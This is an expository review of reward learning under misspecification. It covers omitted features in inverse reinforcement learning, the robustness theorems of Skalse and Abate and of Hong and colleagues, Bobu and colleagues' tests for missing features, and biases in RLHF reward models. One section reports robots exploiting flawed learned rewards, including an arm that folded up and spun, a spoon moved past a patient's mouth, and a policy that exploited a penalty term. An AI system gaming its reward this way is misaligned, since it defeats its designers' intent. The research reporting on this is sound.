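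The bound also shows when omitting a factor does little damage to the inferred weights. If the listed features are Gaussian, uncorrelated and have variance one, the length of the error in their weight vector is at most the standard deviation of the utility that the omitted factor contributes. For the courier, that standard deviation is 1, twice the true speed weight, so the bound does not guarantee that the inferred speed weight has the right sign. If the courier's weight vector for speed and smoothness had length 5, omitting the same dislike of risk could rotate it by at most 11.5°, the angle whose sine is 1/5.

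In small choice sets, however, strong preferences reduce the curvature. With two roads that differ by one unit of speed, the factor $2/c$ is about 10 if the learner allows speed weights from $-1$ to $1$, and about 300 if it allows weights from $-5$ to $5$.

Log-concavity can also fail altogether. Roughly, it requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a parameter rises, it never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which moving up is optimal for parameter values from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10, but not in between.

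### Experiments with one unknown number

Hong and colleagues first tested the relationship on three grids of 8 by 4 cells. An agent could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and had to avoid lava on the way. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The learner inferred only the value of the goal, from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the chance of going astray, and others were too short-sighted. In all three grids, small divergences came with small errors in the goal's value, and the errors grew less than proportionally to the divergence.

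The next tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The learner had to infer which of 32 horizontal positions the pad was in, using 10,000 recorded observations at a time. The demonstrators either misjudged how strongly the engines push the craft sideways or had not finished learning the game, and the pattern was the same as in the earlier tests.

Finally, ten people played a version with simpler controls. They tended to compensate too little for gravity and crashed before reaching pads off to one side. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the pooled play, then gave the learner a series of behavioural models that mixed this policy with near-optimal play. The divergence and the error in the pad's position fell as the share of human play in the model increased.

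These results suggest that ordinary human biases do much less harm than the adversarial one. They provide little evidence about missing features, because the learner could represent everything the demonstrators cared about. Each experiment had a single unknown number, and its true value was within the range that the learner searched.

### Which mistakes preserve the ranking of policies

Skalse and Abate use a stricter standard, the STARC distance, which compares how two rewards rank policies. They call a behavioural model ε-robust to a different way of behaving if four conditions hold for all rewards in a permitted set:

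1. If the model with one reward matches the agent's behaviour under another, the two rewards are at most ε apart.
2. Rewards that produce the same behaviour under the model are at most ε apart.
3. The model can produce every policy that the agent might show.
4. The model and the agent differ for at least one reward.

For a Boltzmann-rational model, these conditions hold only if the agent behaves exactly as the model would under an altered reward, and the alteration is small for every reward in the set. With ε at 0.1, it can rotate a standardised reward by at most 11.5°.

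In 2023, Skalse and Abate worked out when the learned reward ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or at least has the same best policies. The table gives their results for a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality.

| What the learner gets wrong | Same best policies guaranteed? | Same ranking guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| The noise level | Yes | Yes |
| The form of the noise, if every action is possible and the best action is always the most likely | Yes | No |
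| The discount rate | No | No |
| The dynamics | No | No |

A learner that assumes exact optimality has no such tolerance, not even for the best policies.

The first row covers an omitted factor that only adds noise. Risk is such a factor in choices between two roads if it is normally distributed and unrelated to the listed features. But the result allows only one noise level for the whole task. If ice makes risk vary widely in the hills and hardly at all on the plain, the courier will seem more erratic in the hills, and the guarantee no longer applies.

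### A discount rate that is slightly wrong

In 2024 Skalse and Abate proved that an almost correct discount rate does not guarantee an almost correct ranking, although they had expected in 2023 that it would lead to one. However close the assumed rate is to the true one, the learner's model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60°. The result holds for any model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

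Skalse and Abate explain the result with three states, in which an agent can go straight to its destination or stop somewhere on the way. Suppose the courier can drive straight to a customer or go through a toll gate that charges 90.5 now and pays a rebate of 100 one step later. The courier has a weight of 1 on money and a discount factor of 0.90, so the detour is worth

$$-90.5+0.90\times100=-0.5,$$

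and the courier usually drives straight. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.91 calculates that the detour gains 0.5 in money. The only weight on money that reproduces the courier's choices is then −1. The learner concludes that the courier dislikes money exactly as much as the courier really likes it, and its predictions at the toll gate are perfect. With a toll of 900.5 and a rebate of 1,000, an error of 0.001 in the discount factor has the same effect.

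An assistant that plans with both the wrong discount factor and the wrong weight still drives straight at this gate, as the courier would, but elsewhere it would turn down paid work.

Errors in the assumed dynamics can be just as harmful. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid in which a move to the right takes the agent right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. On this grid, a reward of 1 for each outcome is equivalent to a reward of −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal, because both average 1. If moves never slip, the second reward penalises going right. Viano and colleagues had already studied wrong dynamics in 2021 and proposed an algorithm less sensitive to them.

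Another early special case is a mistake about which options the person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheap ones infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging. We can treat being unnoticed as an omitted factor with a very large negative weight.

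Freedman and colleagues proved that such mistakes cause no regret on average if the person would make the same choice from either set and the robot is equally likely to err in either direction. In one grid, however, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal and had to cross lava to reach it. The robot assumed that the person had rejected a path that avoided the lava, so it learned a very inaccurate reward and had a regret of 0.666 compared with a robot that knew the real options.

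### Opposite rewards behind almost identical behaviour

Skalse and Abate also prove that inverse reinforcement learning cannot, in general, tolerate small changes in behaviour. If behaviour varies continuously with the reward, as it does for a Boltzmann-rational agent, then no degree of similarity between two policies guarantees that their rewards are similar.

The simplest reason is that weak preferences barely affect behaviour. Suppose one courier has a speed weight of 0.01 and another has a weight of −0.01. When two roads differ by one unit of speed, the first courier takes the faster road 50.25% of the time and the second takes it 49.75% of the time. Their preferences are opposite, but it would take about 20,000 choices to gather one nat of evidence about which courier is which.

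The problem remains after very small rewards are excluded if the learner still allows every reward of some fixed length. Such a reward can consist almost entirely of potential shaping, plus a tiny preference or its opposite. A fixed feature list may avoid this if no combination of its features amounts to shaping. The curvature condition in Hong and colleagues' theorem has the same effect, because it requires every change in the weights to change behaviour.

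### How much the worst case should count

Skalse and Abate object to Hong and colleagues' analysis on three grounds. It measures error by Euclidean distance, which is a poor guide to how rewards rank policies. It assumes that a single reward fits the data best, which is usually false. It also relies on strong log-concavity, an opaque condition that the paper leaves mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues concede much of this. They call their identifiability assumption "rather strong", give their own counterexample to log-concavity, and suggest better distance measures as future work.

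But Skalse and Abate's negative results are also limited, as they acknowledge in their appendix. Their definition requires every condition to hold for all permitted rewards, so a single bad pair of rewards makes a model fail, even if the learner would do well on most rewards. They suggest restricting the analysis to a set of likely rewards. Their 2023 paper gives an extreme case in which the reward is known to attach to a single transition. The discount rate then no longer affects which policies are best, so a wrong one does no harm if only the best policies matter.

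The toll gate example shows that the two sets of theorems are compatible. At the true weight on money, the learner's model is only 0.12 nats from the courier's behaviour. But money barely affects this choice, because the toll and the rebate almost cancel. If the weight can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the curvature can be as low as 0.059, and Hong and colleagues' bound limits the squared error to 4.2, close to the actual value of 4. So a small divergence is reassuring only if the choices in the data depend strongly on the weights in question.

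For that reason, the objection to log-concavity seems the most serious of the three in practice. The curvature can be estimated from the data once someone has a concrete feature list, but a general assurance that it is "positive" is of little use. The objection to Euclidean distance is easier to answer, because dividing the weight error by the length of the true weights bounds the angle between the estimated and true weights.

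### Why an omitted factor does not fit the conditions

Under Skalse and Abate's definition, the permitted set can be restricted to rewards that are linear in a given feature list. The true reward must still be in the set, and they warn that ensuring this is not straightforward. If the courier's full utility counts as the true reward, a learner that records only speed violates this requirement.

Treating the dislike of risk as a bias restores the requirement but usually violates the third condition. Unless speed determines risk, no weight on speed reproduces the courier's choices, so the data are impossible under the learner's model. Skalse and Abate exclude such cases because algorithms may respond to them differently. A maximum-likelihood fit still gives definite weights, the pseudo-true weights, but the robustness theorems do not cover them.

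At a correlation of one, the third condition holds, since a speed weight of −0.5 matches the courier's behaviour exactly. But the first condition fails for every ε below 1, because the listed part of the courier's utility has a weight of 0.5 on speed and so ranks routes in exactly the opposite order to the learned reward. An assistant that follows the learned reward still causes the courier no loss.

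At a correlation of zero, the result is reversed. The distance from the listed part of the utility is zero, but the courier loses one unit of utility per trip. The listed part is therefore the wrong standard for someone who wants to act on the courier's behalf, though it can be the right one for someone who wants to know how much the courier values speed in itself.

### Experts whom the learner cannot match

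Villin and colleagues allow for experts who do not quite follow the true reward. They assume that some nearby reward in the learner's class explains the expert's behaviour exactly in every available environment. After enough demonstrations, the regret in any of these environments is then at most a constant multiple of

$$\text{estimation error}+\varepsilon_{\text{mis}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ is the largest loss that the expert's own behaviour causes under the true reward. The estimation error shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. No amount of data reduces $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$, so the learner ends up about as good as the expert.

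Skalse and Abate count a wrong noise level, for example, as harmless because it doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it contributes to $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ because Villin and colleagues' measure of regret includes a bonus for randomness. The contribution is at most proportional to the square of the relative error, so the bound is four times as large for an expert whose inverse temperature is 40% below the assumed value as for one who is 20% below it.

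The assumption about a nearby reward rarely holds when a factor is omitted. The courier's best-fitting speed weight changes from city to city, and it rarely fits even one city exactly. The reward also has to be very near the true one. In the earlier ten-step example, the weights can differ from the true ones by only 1/110 in the directions that affect behaviour. The lemma is therefore suited to small mistakes by the expert, but it guarantees nothing when a whole preference is missing.

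In other cases the learner cannot copy the expert because its own range of behaviour is too narrow. For example, a robot may lack a person's dexterity, or a self-driving car may be unable to recognise a hand signal. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, study learners whose available policies do not include the expert's. Because the learner does not know the true reward, it looks for the policy that does best against the least favourable reward in a given class.

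If the dynamics are known and the number of policies is finite, one of their algorithms limits the loss to

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\,\min_{\pi}\|d^{\pi}-d^{E}\|_1+\text{a sampling term},$$

where $d^\pi$ and $d^E$ describe how often the policy and the expert visit each state and take each action. Only the sampling term shrinks with more demonstrations. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a best available policy whose frequencies differ from the expert's by 0.02 in total, the remaining term is 0.6, compared with a highest possible total reward of 10.

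That algorithm has to compare every pair of policies, which is impractical for large classes such as neural networks. A theorem by Jia and colleagues (2024) shows that no algorithm can avoid this kind of problem in general. A task with $H$ steps can have $2^H$ candidate policies, or about a billion for 30 steps, and in the hardest cases the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

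Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore add an assumption about how flexible the learner's policies are. Let $\epsilon_\Pi$ measure how far the best improvement available within the class falls short of the best possible improvement, on average over the states that the expert visits. The measure takes the least favourable reward and starting policy. With unlimited expert data, their second algorithm has a loss of at most

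$$H\epsilon_\Pi+H^2\epsilon+H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal R|}{n}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error in optimising the policy, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate rewards and $n$ is the number of training rounds. More computation reduces the second and third terms. The first remains, but it grows only in proportion to the length of the task, whereas the errors of a learner that merely copies recorded actions can compound and grow with the square of the length.

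The algorithm saves computation by starting its practice runs from states that the expert visited. This can waste effort if the learner could never reach those states itself. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues show that adding starting states from a less skilled demonstrator can help, provided that the learner can reproduce that demonstrator's behaviour and that the added states cover those the learner's best available policy would visit.

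All of these guarantees require the true reward to be in the class of candidate rewards. Suppose a delivery robot that cannot detect ice replaces the courier. If the training data include accident risk, the class can include rewards that penalise it, and the robot can learn to take the road that is safest on average. If the class contains only rewards for speed, the bounds do not limit the loss from accidents.

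## Detecting that a feature is missing, and adding it

Guarantees that require the true utility to be among the candidates are of little use if nobody can tell whether it is. One way to check starts with choices that seem careless under the learner's model, because a person's choices seem that way when they act on a feature the model lacks.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) turned this symptom into a test for robots that people correct by pushing them. The test checks whether any weights explain a person's behaviour well, whereas ordinary inference finds the weights that explain it best. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the test to full demonstrations.

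### Apparent rationality

Suppose a person guides a robot arm that is carrying a cup from a shelf to a table. The learner's three features are the efficiency of the motion, the cup's distance from the table, and its distance from a laptop. A Boltzmann-rational person with weights $w$ and inverse temperature $\beta$ chooses a trajectory $\xi$ with probability $P(\xi\mid w,\beta)$ proportional to $e^{\beta\,w\cdot\Phi(\xi)}$, where $\Phi(\xi)$ is the vector of the trajectory's feature totals.

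Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance. Bobu and colleagues treat it as a second unknown and keep a joint belief $b(w,\beta)$, which gives a probability to every combination of the two. Each demonstration updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(w,\beta)=\frac{P(\xi\mid w,\beta)\,b(w,\beta)}{\sum_{\bar w,\bar\beta}P(\xi\mid\bar w,\bar\beta)\,b(\bar w,\bar\beta)}.$$

A high $\beta$ concentrates the probability on trajectories that are nearly the best under the weight vector $w$, so a mediocre trajectory is very unlikely. A $\beta$ near zero makes all trajectories about equally likely. If the demonstration is mediocre under every $w$, the robot's belief therefore shifts to low values of $\beta$. When the most probable $\beta$ is below a chosen threshold for every $w$, no available utility explains the demonstration. The robot can then stop and ask for help, or ignore the demonstration and continue.

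The weights must have length one, because only the product $\beta w$ affects the probabilities and the threshold would be meaningless if the weights could have any length. With the length fixed, $\beta$ equals the length of the weight vector in an ordinary Boltzmann fit, so the test in effect checks whether that best-fitting vector is short.

The method needs approximations, so Bobu and colleagues considered only 19 directions for the weights and nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100, and sampled 1,500 trajectories instead of using all possible ones. Three demonstrations show how the belief responds.

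| Demonstration | Feature on the list? | Belief about the weights | Belief about $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-optimised path close to the table | Yes | Concentrated on the table feature | Highest available value |
| A person's path close to the table | Yes | Peaks at the table feature, but less sharply | Moderately high |
| Computer-optimised path away from the person's body | No | Spread almost evenly over all directions | Lowest values |

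The third demonstration is as flawless as the first. It looks random only because distance from the body is not on the list.

### Judging a push by its effort

A push shows only a force at one moment, not a whole trajectory. The test for corrections therefore assumes that people dislike effort. Let $u$ be the torques that a person applies to the arm's $k$ joints. The robot computes the smallest push, $u^*$, that would have changed the listed feature totals in the same way. If the person wanted only that change, the likelihood of the actual push is proportional to

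$$\beta^{k/2}\,e^{-\beta\lambda(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2)},$$

where $\lambda$ says how much effort matters. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives the estimate

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2)}.$$

With seven joints and $\lambda=1$, a push with a squared size of 10 gives $\hat\beta=3.5$ if the smallest equivalent push has a squared size of 9, but only 0.5 if it has a squared size of 3. Someone who wants the cup closer to the table would push straight down. A mostly sideways push may also lower the cup, but it wastes effort, so the person probably wanted something else.

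The usual learning rule moves the weights in proportion to the change in feature totals. Bobu and colleagues multiply that step by $p$, the probability that the listed features explain the push:

$$\hat w'=\hat w+\alpha\,p\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R)\big).$$

Here $\xi_R$ is the robot's planned trajectory, $\xi_H$ is the trajectory after the push, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. If $p$ is one, this is the usual rule, and if $p$ is zero, the robot learns nothing from the push. Computing $p$ requires a calibration set of pushes for which the experimenters know what each person was trying to correct.

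### Trials with a seven-joint arm

For the 2020 paper, 12 people guided a seven-joint arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The learner had the same three features throughout.

When the participants tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to the right weights with a high $\beta$. The other two passed too close to the laptop. Because of them, the most probable $\beta$ for all 12 combined was only about 1, compared with about 100 for a single good demonstration. When the participants tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the feature list did not cover, $\beta$ was low for every weight vector.

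Two other cases went less well. When the participants started from a different position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. From one of these paths, the learner inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. In the other case, the participants tried to keep the cup close to the table, a feature that was on the list. The mathematically best path drops to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration was ambiguous. The learner did identify the right feature from all 12 demonstrations together.

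The 2018 paper first reported separate trials of the test for corrections. Twelve people each made single pushes to change the cup's height, its angle or its distance from the person. The estimate $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher when the feature they were trying to change was on the list ($p=0.0017$). Pushes aimed at unlisted features still changed the listed ones noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have picked up preferences the participants did not have.

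Twelve participants then corrected the robot while it was learning. None had used this arm before, and ten had technical backgrounds. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. In each pair, the relevant feature was on the robot's feature list in one task and missing in the other. Each participant tried both the usual learning rule and the new one in random order, without being told how either worked. The experimenters first showed participants the desired trajectory so that everyone had the same goal.

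| Measure | Feature on the list | Feature missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between desired and actual feature totals | No significant difference | Smaller with the new rule ($p=0.001$) |
| Total movement of the weights during learning | No significant difference | Less with the new rule ($p=0.0025$) |

In a survey, participants also reported less unintended learning with the new rule ($p=0.0046$). They did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. That makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push avoids learning something wrong from it but still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

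### Why correlation defeats the test

According to Bobu and colleagues, the biggest limitation is that a missing feature can be mistaken for slight noise when the listed features explain the input fairly well. They also state that the test cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong behavioural model. For instance, a habitual procrastinator or a clumsy person may produce a low $\beta$ even if the feature list is complete. Conversely, attenuation from an unrelated omitted factor may lower $\beta$ too little to cross the threshold.

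The test is weakest when a missing feature is strongly correlated with listed ones, because the fitted weights on the listed features then account for its influence. The courier with a very large set of routes is a severe example. The true weights are 0.5 on speed, 0.5 on smoothness and −1 on risk, and the log omits risk. Smoothness is unrelated to the other two features. Apparent rationality is the length of the fitted weight vector.

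| Correlation of speed and risk | Fitted weights (speed, smoothness) | Apparent rationality | Directional error | Prediction error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 55° | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | (0, 0.5) | 0.50 | 66° | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | (−0.4, 0.5) | 0.64 | 86° | 0.095 |
| 1 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 90° | 0 |

The courier appears equally rational in the first and last rows, although the learner gets the listed weights right in the first and the sign of the speed weight wrong in the last. As the correlation rises from 0.5 to 1, the courier appears more rational while the direction of the learned weights gets worse.

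The problem is clearest for someone who cares only about the missing feature, like the people who were protecting their clothes from coffee. Their true weights on the listed features are zero, so in the Gaussian case the fitted weights consist entirely of the bias $\Sigma_{11}^{-1}\Sigma_{12}w_2$. Apparent rationality is the length of that bias, so the test yields higher confidence when the learner infers a stronger preference that does not exist.

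A test based on prediction error would not make that mistake, but it would have less to detect as the correlation rose. Varied situations help both kinds of test. In the trial where some paths avoided both the body and the laptop, others took the shortest way past the laptop. The value of $\beta$ for all 12 demonstrations together was lower than when people were actually avoiding the laptop.

*Should Robots be Obedient? (2017)* proposes a different check, for robots that infer a person's utility from orders. It measures how likely the robot would be to follow its first order. A robot that adopts the best-fitting utility after one order can usually find a utility that makes the order sensible, so frequent refusals at that stage suggest that a feature is missing.

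### Teaching the missing feature

Once a robot has detected that a feature is missing, someone has to add it. TRGreedy chooses from a fixed set of teachable features and requires the true weights. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) introduces FERL, a method in which a person instead teaches the robot a feature that nobody has defined in advance.

1. A person pushes the robot, and the estimated $\beta$ falls below the threshold.
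2. The robot asks for several feature traces. For each one, the person moves the arm from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above the laptop outwards.
3. A neural network learns to score positions between 0 and 1 so that the score falls along every trace. The starting points of all the traces should have similar scores, and so should the end points.
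4. The robot adds the network to its feature list with a weight of zero, and then uses the original push to update the weights.

Traces provide a lot of data for little work, because any two positions on a trace form a comparison. A trace of 39 positions, the average in the experiments, contains 741 pairs, so ten traces provide about 7,400 comparisons. A demonstration of the whole task is less specific, since it has to show both what matters and how much it matters.

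Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with a neural network that learned the reward from demonstrations and had access to the known features. They used three tasks on a real robot arm, each with two known features and one missing. FERL's reward was closer to the true reward with every amount of data they tried, up to ten traces or demonstrations. Twelve people also taught three features in a simulator. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to random ones, and led to better rewards than the network learned from an expert's demonstrations. However, the experimenters had told these people which features to teach, and an expert supplied the pushes that set the weights. Someone who wants the robot to make them comfortable may not know where to start a trace.

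In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) also used traces to build an entire feature list from scratch. This usually worked better than learning from demonstrations alone, though the results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

FERL's trigger can fail to detect a missing feature when a known feature correlates with it. If distance from the laptop can stand in for distance from the person, $\beta$ stays high and the robot never asks for a trace. Correlations also interfere with teaching. Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to train the network on both positions and orientations because some of them were spuriously correlated, so they reported results for one or the other.

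Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) address these correlations in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*. Dragging an arm away from a laptop also changes its posture, the length of its path and its distance from the edge of the table. Their method, FERRET, can instead replay the same motion while the person rearranges the objects until the motion is acceptable. Because the arm moves the same way each time, only the arrangement of the objects can explain why the motion became acceptable.

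Ngui and colleagues tested this with a laptop that the robot should avoid and a harmless cup beside it. When the arm moved in the traces, none of the models learned that only the laptop mattered. When the laptop moved instead, a model with hand-built measurements of each object's position relative to the robot's hand came close to the true feature. FERL did not connect the feature with the laptop, and two models that learned the spatial relations marked too wide an area as dangerous. The researchers made all the traces themselves and have not yet run a user study.

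Sometimes the list contains a feature but not the condition that determines how much it matters. A robot's distance from a stove matters when the stove is hot and hardly at all when it is cold, and no single weight on distance can express this. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) learn a version of each feature that adapts to such conditions. They show a person two situations and ask in which one the robot better respects the feature. The person can also answer "equally", as they would for two positions near a cold stove. In simulation, the method needed a tenth as many preference questions as its competitors to reach the same accuracy. Someone must still name the basic features first.

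### Features on the list that people taught badly

Two papers from 2026 address a different problem, in which every relevant feature is on the list but some received too little attention during the demonstrations.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. People tend to keep a feature steady when they are paying attention to it. If distance from the laptop varies widely, for example, the person may not care about it or may have been busy keeping the cup upright. The robot compares the variation with that of simulated demonstrators, names the doubtful feature and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. The fit then gives the old and new demonstrations different values of $\beta$ for each feature, depending on what the person was presumably attending to.

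In a user study, 12 people taught a real robot arm to carry a mug. The robot only asked for more demonstrations, showed what it had learned so far before asking, or named the doubtful feature. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the learned reward rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it only asked and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned.

The choice of $\beta$ values accounts for most of this difference. Only the demonstrations given after the robot named a feature received separate values. When Merker and colleagues removed the separate values, quality fell by 0.017 in that condition too, and when they applied them to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature helped mainly because it justified assuming where the person's attention was. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the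 results do not test the detection step.

*Asking Smarter Questions* replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two trajectories. Merker and colleagues start from the weights that the demonstrations suggest, then edit the robot's initial belief about them. They keep the belief about well-taught features, erase it for badly taught ones and set the weights of irrelevant ones close to zero. The robot then asks the questions it expects to learn the most from. Across 20 simulated combinations of scenes and badly taught features, this improved the reward by an average of 13.0% after five questions, compared with standard question selection. The largest improvement in any combination was 30.8%, after four questions.

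Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two badly taught features, under four conditions. The edited belief and a sentence naming the feature each improved the learned reward significantly ($p<0.001$ for both), and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. The sentence also made the questions easier to answer. As in the earlier study, the robot was given the correct diagnosis. In the simulations, when only one feature was badly taught, the learned reward improved at first and then got worse, because people whose attention is directed to a single feature give no information about how to trade it off against the others.

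Neither method can find an unlisted feature, because the robot cannot measure how much that feature varies. A missing feature could even mislead them. If a courier avoids ice that the log does not record, the speed of the chosen roads may vary from day to day, and the learner might ask for more demonstrations that focus on speed.

### The price of a longer list

An alternative to detecting missing features is to list everything that might matter from the start. *Should Robots be Obedient?* gives this approach some support, concluding that too many features are "far better" than too few. With extra features, its robots eventually performed as well as they would have with the correct list, whereas a robot that lacked features would sometimes have done better by just following orders.

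"Eventually" can take a long time, though. Suppose the log for the courier with a very large set of routes includes $k$ irrelevant features, uncorrelated with everything else and with a variance of one. After $n$ trips, the fitted weight on each is its average over the chosen routes, which differs from zero by chance, with a variance of $1/n$. Since prediction error is half the variance of the error in utility, the irrelevant features add on average

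$$\frac{k}{2n}\ \text{nats}.$$

With 100 such features, the loss is 0.5 nats after 100 trips, as much as the courier's model loses by omitting risk when risk is unrelated to speed. After 10,000 trips, it is 0.005 nats.

Correlated features make the problem harder, because the data may not show which of them a person cares about. Bobu and colleagues point out that a robot shown one demonstration that keeps a cup away from a laptop could equally conclude that the person likes curved paths. A neural network that works from raw positions can represent a vast number of such explanations. It needs a large and varied set of demonstrations to rule them out, and the reward it learns may fail in situations far from any of those demonstrations.

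A long list also weakens the test for missing features. With 100 irrelevant features and 100 trips, a courier who chose routes at random would have a fitted weight vector with a length of about $\sqrt{k/n}=1$. The real courier's true weights on speed and risk have a length of 1.12, nearly the same, so random choices would look like firm preferences. The only remedy Bobu and colleagues see is more data and more variety, since in a rich enough model some hypothesis will explain almost any single demonstration.

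One compromise is to start with a long list of features and have a language model shorten it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, GPT-5.2 judged which of eight features mattered for carrying a coffee cup, so that the robot would not ask people about a fork or an apple. This also saved computation, because the number of possible sets of badly taught features doubles with every feature on the list. But GPT-5.2 was instructed to reject any feature whose importance was unclear, and a filter like that can remove a feature someone cares about, leaving the feature set incomplete again.

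## Missing information in reward models trained on human comparisons

To train a chatbot on human judgements, developers show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a neural network to predict the choices. The network, called a reward model, learns its own features from the text instead of using a list written by the developers. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

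The network learns its own features, so nobody has to list every relevant one in advance. But it still can't use information missing from its input, such as who the judge was. It can also learn features that are only correlated with what the judges liked, such as the length of an answer.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models rest on a 1952 model by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If $r$ is the reward, the probability that a judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

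$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}=\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Reward model training treats each human comparison as a Boltzmann-rational choice between two answers. Under this assumption, an answer wins 73% of comparisons if its reward is one unit higher than the other's, and 95% if its reward is three units higher. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

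Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in reward. Unlimited comparisons would therefore determine the reward up to an additive constant if the judges followed the model, agreed with each other and saw everything that matters, and if the network received the same information. Real data usually violate several of these conditions.

### Accurate rewards that produce bad policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) ran an early systematic study with simulated robots. They used the true reward to label pairs of recorded runs and trained a network on 52,326 of these comparisons. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

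| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one, so the fault was in the reward, not the robot's training. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded runs approached the mouth from the front. The network rewarded a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller absolute distance, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

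These networks received all the information they needed and lacked only variety in their data. Tien and colleagues then hid the food from the reward model in the feeding task. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food either, so only the reward model needed that information.

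Irrelevant inputs did more harm here than in the courier's log, where the harm faded as more trips were recorded. In the reaching task, fast rotation was slightly correlated with high reward in the data, and the network gave it a small positive weight. But the arm could spin much faster than it had in the recorded runs, so it folded up and spun. The robot performed much better when Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs. When they instead penalised it for leaving the range of the training data, it exploited the penalty term too and did even worse.

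Accuracy was also a poor guide to which reward would work best. In tests with noisy judgements, some networks with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than networks trained on less data that reached only 98.5%.

### Differences between judges that the data leave out

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but does not reach the reward model, such as the judge's identity or the instructions the judge received. They prove that when there is hidden context, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory that here equals the probability that an answer beats a randomly chosen alternative.

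The proof is short if the network can give each answer any score and the comparisons pair answers at random. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of judges who prefer $a$ to $b$, and count a comparison of an answer with itself as half a win. Setting the derivative of the likelihood to zero gives

$$\sum_b p(a,b)=\sum_b\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big).$$

This is feature matching again, where the matched total is each answer's number of wins. The right side is the same increasing function of $r(a)$ for every answer, so an answer with more wins gets a higher reward.

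Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises school students on university admission. Most of its users come from well-off families and don't want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off, and everyone picks the answer that is worth more to them.

| Answer | Value to well-off users | Value to poorer users | Average value | Comparisons won | Fitted reward |
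|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 90% | 1.89 |
| Campus visits | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 40% | 0 |
| Grant information | 1 | 20 | 4.8 | 20% | −0.70 |

Grant information has the lowest fitted reward despite having the highest average value, because a comparison records which answer a user prefers but not by how much. More comparisons would not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from this kind of data.

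The ranking of two answers can also depend on a third. Suppose 60% of judges rank A above B above C, and 40% rank B above C above A. Most judges prefer A to B, but B gets the higher reward because every judge prefers it to C. Without C in the comparisons, A would get the higher reward.

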